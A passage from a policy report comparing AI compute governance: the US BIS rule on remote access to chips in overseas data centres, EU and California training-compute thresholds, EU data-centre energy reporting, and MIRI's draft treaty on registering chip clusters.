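The ownership check is broader than the test for needing a licence. Suppose a company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company, but Chinese investors hold 40% of its shares. The provider has to find out about the shareholding, but the rule does not clearly require a licence to serve the company, because it does not meet the headquarters test. The shareholding might be a reason to ask whether the company is renting on somebody else's behalf. A start-up that moved its real head office from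 Shanghai to Singapore would also stop meeting the test, even if its staff and investors stayed the same.

The headquarters test works best against subsidiaries. Megaspeed's customer Apex is a Singapore company, but Alibaba owns it, so its own address makes no difference. BIS has used the same test for chip sales since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, because companies might have thought it lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip seller applies the test once, to a buyer it is about to supply, while a cloud provider has to apply it to a changing set of customers and to their customers.

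A provider can afford a thorough check on a rental near the threshold, since 760 H100s rent for about $18 million a year at the October 2026 transaction price. The check costs much more relative to the rental when a customer rents only one server, and such customers can matter if the provider has to add their rentals together.

### When a change of use counts as a transfer

Export controls usually apply when goods move. A company buys chips for a permitted purpose, the seller ships them, and the seller's part is over. If the owner later uses the chips for something else in the same building, nothing crosses a border.

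The Export Administration Regulations nevertheless cover this case as a "transfer (in-country)", which Section 734.16 defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The item doesn't have to move or be sold. When a provider rents out chips it still owns and runs, it is debatable whether the provider or the tenant is the end user. The end use is easier to determine, because the provider used the chips for another purpose before and now uses them to supply a Chinese company.

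BIS has explicitly applied this definition to data centres. If a foreign data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to a company from one of the listed countries after the original export, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original sale. A company that bought its H100s second-hand therefore has the same duty as one that ordered them from Nvidia.

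The rule covers rented computing capacity, which the other duties discussed so far handle badly. Neither a register of chip owners nor a report on cluster size would have recorded SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If the site had been in Norway and the tenant had been ByteDance, the rule would have required a licence before ByteDance got access. The rule applies whether the owner is a cloud company or a developer renting out its own research cluster for the first time.

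However, the rule is harder to enforce than controls on shipments. Customs officers can stop a container, and a chip supplier has its own export licences to protect. A change of tenant involves only the owner and the customer, both of whom may want the deal. BIS will learn of it if the owner applies for a licence, or afterwards from an informant, an inspection or the press.

A rental can also come under the rule when the tenant's ownership changes. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that already rents 2,000 H100s, the rule would cover the company because of its new ultimate parent, even though its contract, chips and staff are the same. To avoid supplying the company without a licence, the provider would need a contract that requires customers to report changes of ownership and lets it suspend service while it applies for one.

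### From 500 H100s to a second site

Suppose a Norwegian company buys H100s for its own research and installs them at two unconnected sites. Norway is not one of the five countries with a separate licence requirement. The company later rents 500 spare chips at its first site to the subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The table shows what happens if the customer then wants 300 more.

| What the Norwegian company does | TPP provided to the customer | Licence needed? |
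|---|---|---|
| Rents out 500 H100s at the first site | 7.92 million | No |
| Adds 300 at the same site | 12.67 million | Yes, before adding them |
| Provides the 300 at the second site instead, with no link between the sites | 7.92 million and 4.75 million | No |
| Later links the two sites | 12.67 million across both | Yes, before linking them |

The company could add 257 chips at the first site without a licence, but not 300. In the last row, it needs a licence even though the customer gets no additional chips. The network engineers who connect the sites may not realise that they are creating an export control problem, so the company's lawyers have to review network changes as well as new contracts.

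BIS wrote the provision on "linked data centers" to stop providers from splitting a large rental between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that work as one system, with a network that lets them pool machines, move jobs between sites and keep copies of the same data. A connection used only for overnight backups would probably not make data centers linked.

BIS's September 2024 draft on cluster reporting used network speed to decide which machines belonged together. The new definition depends on how the operator runs its sites. Data centres hundreds of kilometres apart could count as linked if a cloud company spreads customers' requests over them, even if it can't train one model across them. SpaceX had trouble training across its campuses around Memphis, but similar campuses in a foreign country would count as linked if they ran as one service. This approach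 is right for running finished models, since copies of a model at different sites need little communication, but it can overstate what the tenant could do in training.

The definition could cause the most trouble for ordinary cloud providers. Suppose a provider has 20 linked data centres, and 100 Chinese start-ups each rent one server with eight H100s somewhere in the network, for a total of 800 H100s. If BIS counts the customers together, the provider has passed the threshold without a single large Chinese customer, and new chips for any of the 20 sites might need a licence.

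For this reason, Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to consider using separate computing power for customers from the listed countries. The provider could serve those customers from one data centre that shares no work with the others. If those customers used more than the threshold there, the provider would still need a licence for that site, but it could keep buying chips for the other 19 without one. However, the isolated chips couldn't take on other customers' work when idle. Some providers will probably limit their sales to Chinese customers or turn them away instead.

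A provider could also stay under the threshold by giving one customer 750 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This arrangement would suit running a chatbot but would be poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips could not exchange results quickly enough. The rule on linked sites therefore hinders training more than it hinders running finished models.

### Recommender systems and existing rentals

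The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products on shopping sites or choose videos on social media. BIS exempted them on the grounds that they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large social media and online retail businesses outside China.

The same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. If ByteDance rented 10,000 B200s in Thailand to recommend videos and then used them for a language model, the end use would have changed and the data centre would need a licence, but the provider would first have to notice the change. Measuring power consumption and network traffic can help, but may not distinguish the two uses, because recommender systems also need training and developers increasingly build them from the same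 kinds of neural network as language models. To be certain, the provider would have to ask for access to the customer's code, or at least a written declaration to compare with its measurements.

Data centres that were already serving companies from the listed countries above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to a provider that plans to expand every year, because it needs continued access to American chips. A company that owns one finished cluster and has a tenant for the next five years has less to lose, although it will eventually want replacement chips and technical support.

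Ninety days is also long enough to finish some very large training runs. If ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was running by November, the company could train two models on it before the deadline, using 10^26 FLOP for each.

Comments are due only four weeks before the licence deadline. BIS could extend the grace period if the comments revealed serious problems, but providers can't count on that and have to prepare their applications under the rule as it stands. A separate 30-day grace period covers chips that were already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect.

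### Five countries with their own licence requirement

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips may reach buyers who could not get them legally. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, even if a local hospital will be the only user. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

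The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that someone files the necessary reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exception covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than the threshold to ByteDance still needs a licence for that use. The table shows how the two requirements combine, assuming that each tenant uses 2,000 H100s.

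| Owner of the data centre | Location | Tenant | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| American company | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American company | Malaysia | ByteDance | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese company | Japan | Tencent | No | Yes |
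| American company | Ohio | ByteDance | No | No |

The control on data centres works only if somebody knows who the tenant is, and the country requirement partly makes up for this main weakness. A Malaysian buyer that conceals a Chinese customer from its supplier still has to obtain a licence, and BIS can ask who will use the chips and who is paying for them. Those questions would have been useful in Aolani's case, since it is unclear who is paying for ByteDance's cluster. There is no such second check in Japan. A provider that wants to hide its tenants now has a reason to build in a country that is not on the list, which is presumably why BIS made the list easy to extend.

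The licence requirement could cause problems for companies in the five countries because, as Morrison Foerster describe it, it covers chips sent "to or within" them. An owner in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence to sell used H100s to another company in the same city. An in-country transfer also includes a change of end use, so the rule, read literally, might require a Malaysian data centre to get a licence whenever it gives its chips a new purpose, even for a local customer and far below the threshold. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted this, because it would make the threshold for Chinese customers pointless in Malaysia, but companies have good reason to ask for clarification.

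The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and it affects fewer countries but treats them more strictly. Under the Diffusion Rule, Malaysia would have had an allowance of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Now it has none, and all capacity except what American companies own depends on individual licences. This is likely to shift construction towards American cloud companies, as SemiAnalysis expected the Diffusion Rule to do. BIS would then get monthly reports on a larger share of the region's chips.

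### Capacity outside the rule

The rule's biggest omission is computing capacity in the United States. An in-country transfer by definition happens within a foreign country, and a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Ohio is not an export. BIS describes the rule as a control on "overseas data centers". ByteDance could therefore rent tens of thousands of B200s in Ohio without anyone needing a licence under this rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the remote access bill before Congress as an attempt to bring some foreign use of US-hosted computing power under export law.

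The rule also leaves rentals below the threshold unrestricted, even when one customer rents from several unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and run its models on 7,000 chips. No single rental would be near the threshold, and the providers' data centres would not meet the rule's definition of linked. But the company would find it very hard to train one large model that way.

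Making a chip outside the United States does not usually exempt it. The control covers advanced AI chips in specific export categories, and BIS has kept its rule that foreign-made chips in these categories fall under American law if their production relied on certain American technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip from Taiwan or South Korea meets that condition. Only slower chips and chips made without American technology are clearly outside the control. BIS also tightened its checks on foreign factories. A factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer not on BIS's approved lists must presume that the processor is a restricted AI chip. Designers in China and the other countries where a licence is required, which now include the five, have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

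Tenants who conceal their ownership are a more serious problem than foreign chips. If a shell company in Dubai presents false documents and the provider checks them properly, the provider does not know that it is serving a Chinese developer and doesn't need a licence. The developer can use the chips until somebody finds out. BIS can then put the shell company on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed a week after publishing the rule, but a new shell company costs very little to set up.

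The rule also places no new limit on the finished model. BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The government had never enforced that category, so its repeal changes little in practice.

### Reasons and objections

BIS calls the control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". It made little sense to restrict chip sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia but let the subsidiary rent the same chips next door. BIS says Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power could threaten the United States in several ways, including through cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. In a separate press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says it also wants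 to keep promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes.

The rule treats renting and buying differently, although the argument from consistency is strong. BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, but for sales to Chinese companies it presumes denial in most cases, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). In January 2026 BIS relaxed this to case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200. The B200 is well above that TPP limit, so BIS will normally refuse a Chinese company that wants to buy B200s, but it may approve a Malaysian provider that wants to rent the same chips to that company.

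Those who think a company should not be able to rent what it cannot buy could fairly call the rule too weak, and could also point to the unrestricted access to data centres in the United States. Much depends on how BIS uses its discretion. If it refuses nearly every application for a large training cluster, case-by-case review will differ little from a presumption of denial. Such review also lets the government grant some licences with conditions, such as monitoring of the tenant's work, which is close to what Heim and Egan recommended in 2023.

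BIS's own role is a further reason for doubt. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, cites newspaper reports that officials had disagreed considerably about chip rentals and that the Commerce Department, which will now decide on the licences, leaned towards a more lenient approach.

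Stuttaford welcomes the rule as overdue, as does John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls the rule "an important step" that will help protect America's lead in AI.

The legal objections concern BIS's powers and its treatment of past projects. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if the government now treats their earlier rentals as legally doubtful. The opinions dealt with particular facts, but for years BIS let companies build a multi-billion-dollar business on the common reading of them without correcting it.

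A provider could also argue that BIS lacks the authority to regulate remote access. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give it that power, and Latham & Watkins noted at the time that many people saw a gap in BIS's authority. The provider could say that Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. BIS can reply that it is regulating the use of exported chips, which it has long done, and that the bill would cover more, including machines in the United States. That reply seems persuasive for chips that a company exports from now on with a Chinese tenant in mind. It seems less persuasive for a Norwegian company that bought its chips years ago with no conditions attached and now needs American permission to choose a customer.

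Such a company would struggle to get a court to hear its case. As Johnson reports, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without advance notice or public comment. The act also exempts export rules from most of the judicial review that applies to other federal regulations. Foreign providers may do better by persuading their own governments to complain.

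The industry's most practical complaints are about the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites, both of which Morrison Foerster identifies as key subjects for comments. A threshold of 760 H100s is low for companies that install chips by the tens of thousands, and it will cover more customers as chips get faster, since 121 chips rated at 100,000 TPP each would be enough to reach it. BIS could raise the threshold regularly or apply it to each customer separately. Raising it would spare small commercial users but allow more computing power for running advanced models. Counting each customer separately would help ordinary clouds but encourage Chinese developers to rent through several companies that appear unrelated.

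Foreign governments also have reasons to object. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible responses, including import restrictions and stricter treatment under US export rules. The US could therefore penalise Malaysia and Singapore for private data centre rentals that are legal under local law. China may also respond, and Stuttaford expects that it could again use rare earths to retaliate.

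## Rules keyed to the trained model or to the building: the EU and California

Under the BIS rule, a Norwegian company may need a licence because it links two of its sites or because a Chinese group buys its tenant. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead apply to the finished model. They count the operations that went into it, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were. A separate EU reporting scheme for data centres covers the building, whatever its chips are computing.

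### The EU threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The Act calls these companies "providers", but this report uses "model providers" to distinguish them from companies that rent out chips. If a model has "systemic risk", its model provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

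The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these obligations. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The location of the chips is irrelevant. A company in Shanghai that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia and offers it in France has the same duties as one that trains in Paris. Offering a model includes selling access over the internet, building it into a chatbot, and using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others. A model that never leaves the research stage is not covered, however much computing it took.

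Model providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. Large training runs take planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main run starts. A company whose estimate is below 10^25 operations has to keep tracking the total, because later training can still push the model over the threshold.

A model provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. Its safety measures are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

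### What counts as training compute

As a general rule, model providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of computing to include and to exclude.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
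| Training any earlier model whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from (distillation) |
| | Failed experiments, and training the auxiliary models that score answers |

The entry on synthetic data matters for clusters that change use. A cluster might answer users' questions by day and generate training examples for the next model at night. The chips run a finished model in both cases, but only the night's work counts toward the next model's compute total. A cloud company measuring power and network traffic would have trouble telling the two apart, so the count depends on the developer's own logs. The exception for public data is odd, because a developer could apparently exclude the compute used to generate a dataset by publishing the dataset.

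The EU threshold counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, unlike US export rules. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may train the same model in half the time, but the number of operations hardly changes, so the switch does not help it stay below the threshold.

### California's threshold and revenue test

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

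California's law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

A second test identifies large developers, which have the heaviest duties. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines affiliates by direct or indirect control, so a parent company's revenue counts even if it owns the developer through several holding companies. Renting chips from a company does not make a developer its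 affiliate, so SpaceX's revenue does not count toward Anthropic's total just because Anthropic rents its chips.

Renting out chips can nevertheless change a developer's status, because the rent counts as revenue. At the October 2026 transaction price, about 21,000 H100s rented all year would bring in $500 million. A developer with few paying users could therefore become "large" by leasing out a cluster it had stopped using. Conversely, a start-up with no revenue could use its investors' money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and stay outside the large category for at least a year.

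An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a test based on training cost instead. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis. This test treated owned and rented chips alike but depended on a volatile price. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers, or $192 million at October's price. With 8-bit numbers, the same training would take half as many chip-hours and cost $96 million, so the law would not have covered the model.

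Congress may override SB 53. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension would apply to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), which probably include SB 53. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. The EU threshold would still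 apply to any model that American developers offer in Europe.

### One model, three clusters and a customer

Suppose a developer starts training a model on its own chips, continues on two rented clusters and then licenses the model to a customer, which fine-tunes it on chips rented elsewhere. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 40% utilisation throughout and the usual conversion from capacity to training compute.

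| Stage | Chips and time | Training compute (FLOP) | Who has usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cluster | 5,000 H100s, 30 days | 5.2 × 10^24 | Developer |
| First rented cluster | 4,000 H100s, 30 days | 4.1 × 10^24 | Developer and first cloud company |
| Second rented cluster | 2,000 B200s, 20 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | Developer and second cloud company |
| Developer's total | | 1.24 × 10^25 | Developer only |
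| Customer's fine-tuning | 1,000 H100s, 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | Customer and its cloud company |

No single cluster comes near 10^25, but the developer's total passes it on the fifth day of the second rental. Under the guidelines, the developer calculates the operations for each period with a constant number of chips and adds up the results. If it planned all three stages from the start, it should have notified the Commission before using any of its own chips. If it rented the second cluster only because the model needed more work, the two weeks run from when it knew that the total would pass the threshold.

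The company that puts the model on the market under its own name has to add up the computing used to train it, even if a contractor did the training. If the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model provider. It has to estimate the training computing, which can be difficult because it didn't train the model.

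California's SB 53 would count the three stages in the same way, but their total is an eighth of its threshold. With ten times as many chips at each stage, the law would apply too.

### When a customer becomes the model provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. As an indicative test, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer used a quarter of that. It would have to run its 1,000 chips for 120 days to reach the threshold.

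Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the customer may not know what a third of it is. If the customer can't estimate the figure either, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, which the customer would reach after 96 days. A customer that passes the limit takes on all the duties for a systemic-risk model and must itself notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

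The one-third test leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If training the original model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a customer used another 10^24 to modify it, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25. But the customer's share is too small to make the customer the model's provider, and the developer's share is below 10^25. Neither would have to notify anyone, although the Commission could designate the model if it learned of the model's capabilities.

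Who runs the fine-tuning also matters. Many developers let customers submit training data over the internet but keep the modified weights on the developer's own servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and a footnote to the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the operations used for fine-tuning are added to the developer's own total.

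SB 1047 would have given fine-tuning a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 instead counts fine-tuning toward the same 10^26 total as the original training. A customer that fine-tunes another company's model, adding a few percent to its training compute, probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

### Checking the developer's total

Cloud companies' records can confirm most of the figures for the two rented clusters. The invoices would show 2.88 million H100-hours and 960,000 B200-hours, but not utilisation. The developer's own cluster has no invoices, so the Commission would have to rely on the developer's logs, perhaps supported by electricity bills and purchase records.

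The utilisation estimate can decide whether the reported compute crosses the threshold. The guidelines accept any estimate that the model provider honestly believes to be accurate within 30%. If the developer put its utilisation at 31% instead of the true 40%, it would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold and still within the 30% margin.

The guidelines also offer a second method, which the Commission could use as a check. For many large language models,

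training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

For a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 13.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP without any information about chips. A developer that claimed 9.6 × 10^24 would then have to explain the difference. The Commission could verify the parameter count by examining the model, but would need the training logs to verify the token count. The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is a growing problem as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

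According to the guidelines, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not appear to require cloud companies to report what their customers train, so the Commission will normally see invoices only if the developer provides them. A rule like the abandoned American cloud proposal would fill that gap for rented chips.

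### The debate on training thresholds

Critics of thresholds, such as Omaar in her comments on the American reporting rule, doubt that computing is a good measure of what a model can do. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers a threshold the most suitable approach for now. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

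Efficiency gains are the most serious objection. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. Matching a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 10^25 in 2027 and half that in 2028, which is below the EU threshold. Distillation makes this worse, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training doesn't count toward the small model's total.

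Computing also keeps getting easier to obtain. Renting enough H100s to perform 10^25 operations cost only about $19 million at October 2026 prices. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering many ordinary ones.

The Commission can adjust the EU threshold or add other benchmarks without a new law, and the Act mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, abilities that used to qualify no longer do, which is a reason to raise the threshold. California's law is concerned with absolute harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists several, including expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people. A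 model that can help build a weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist, so efficiency gains are a reason for California to lower its threshold.

Another objection is that the threshold doesn't count computation at run time, although many models give better answers when they work on a question for longer. Two companies could get very different results from the same model, with the same training compute, if one ran it for a few seconds per question and the other for hours on thousands of chips. The threshold does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. The Commission also advises providers who contest a model's classification to describe the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once, both of which affect what it can do at run time. Still, the number of chips available to a user matters more here than how the model was trained,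 so a limit on capacity, like the one in the BIS rule, suits this problem better.

Finally, thresholds rely on companies to report themselves, even though reporting brings them extra obligations. Self-reporting seems fairly reliable for large developers, because many of their employees know roughly how much computing a training run used and the companies risk heavy fines. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can alert it to models it has overlooked. These safeguards are weaker for a little-known developer that trains on its own chips, because outsiders may not suspect anything until they see what the model can do. The Commission could then designate the model, but only after its release.

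### Reporting by building

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 made public reporting mandatory for data centres with a power demand above 500 kW, and a 2024 regulation set out the details, according to the European Commission. Owners and operators must do the reporting. At roughly 1.4 kW per GPU, the ratio at Colossus 1, 500 kW is enough for about 360 H100s, so the scheme covers far smaller sites than the 2023 US order did.

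The reports cover items such as energy use, water use and floor area, but not AI chips, tenants or workloads. A site with 50 MW of IT equipment could hold about 36,000 H100s or only ordinary web servers. If the owner trained its own models there and then rented the whole site to a competitor, the next report could be identical. If an idle cluster were put to use, reported energy use would rise, but the annual total would not show whether the new work was training.

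The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published on 21 September, would put some information about each data centre on a public label. The label would cover energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, on-site clean power and how flexibly the site can adjust its consumption to the grid, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine the regulation. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028.

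The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, graded sites from A to G by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole site divided by the energy used by its IT equipment. A site that uses 46 gigawatt-hours a year, 40 of them for IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.15 and gets an A. The ratio measures how little energy goes on cooling and other overheads, so a site can get an A even if its chips waste most of their power waiting for data. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the IT equipment.

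An AI regulator might want to add information about chips and tenants to the EU's existing energy reporting scheme for data centres. Operators would resist, because even the current reports have raised confidentiality problems, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* notes. The regulator could keep the extra information confidential, but it would still need faster updates than the scheme provides. The scheme also covers only buildings in the EU, whereas many models on the European market come from elsewhere.

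### Computing in the Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the proposal was still in the legislative process in November and that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

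The proposal mostly concerns building and sharing computing capacity. The EU and its member states would have to set aside capacity, where available, for selected advanced AI projects. EuroCloud, a federation of public bodies, would make it easier to share idle capacity, somewhat like China's national network but only within the public sector. The proposal defines "frontier AI" by how close a model is to the state of the art and sets no threshold in FLOP. Control of a cloud company would matter when public bodies buy its services, but not when a private developer rents its chips.

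Article 15, the provision closest to a register, would require the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centres and the gap between them. But it doesn't require operators to report their chips, and the Commission can't get the capacity figure from existing energy reports. Unless Parliament and the Council add a reporting requirement, the Commission will have to estimate Europe's AI capacity from outside sources, much as Epoch AI does for the world.

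## Registering the hardware itself: a proposed treaty and location checks on chips

Some proposals would track AI chips from the factory through each later sale and move, which would show regulators where the chips are, as the EU's count of training operations and reports on buildings would not. The most far-reaching is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop companies from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. MIRI expects human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition of countries led by the US and China. A joint technical body would run inspections, and either the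 US or China could veto its decisions. A much more modest American bill, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters check where their chips are.

### Clusters of more than 16 H100s

The treaty would apply to every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory). Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same jobs over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each are therefore a covered cluster if they are in one building, even if they aren't connected. Ten H200s exceed the memory limit, although they are only as fast as ten H100s, because each has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

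Member countries would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer would have to let the technical body examine its code and data. The EU and California place duties on developers who train models with more than 10^25 and 10^26 operations, respectively, but allow the training. The treaty would prohibit new runs well below those thresholds, including any as large as the one for China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

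Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size to fit these limits. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner of unregistered chips could do small experiments but could not break the ban quickly.

### What would happen to chips that companies already own or rent

Member countries would have 120 days to register their covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Any planned transfer would require 14 days' notice to the technical body and its approval. Inspectors would monitor chip factories, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Groups of chips below the threshold would not be registered, although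 the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid registration.

Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands once inspectors had secured them and installed monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to shared sites, where their owners would use them over a network. Governments could instead buy the chips, or offer owners cheap electricity to encourage the move.

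The draft treaty has no separate rules for owners and tenants. Its register would list machines but not the customers using them, and the draft does not say whether a lease counts as a transfer when the chips stay where they are. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic might therefore have left the register unchanged. Inspectors would probably have noticed the new use anyway, because they would monitor every covered cluster continuously. They could require the operator to declare its workloads, then check the declarations by measuring power use and network traffic or rerunning some of the declared jobs.

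The treaty's rules for foreign tenants would also differ from BIS's, depending mainly on how tenants use the chips rather than on who they are. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from members, but they could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would know whether anyone was using those chips for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues add that the coalition could ban such rentals too if necessary.

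Inspectors could also make it physically difficult to put a cluster to some new uses. If they limited a site's network to speeds suited to running finished models but not to training large ones, the owner could rent the site to one company after another with little risk that a tenant would train a large model there. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

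Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

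### Three thresholds and the capacity above them

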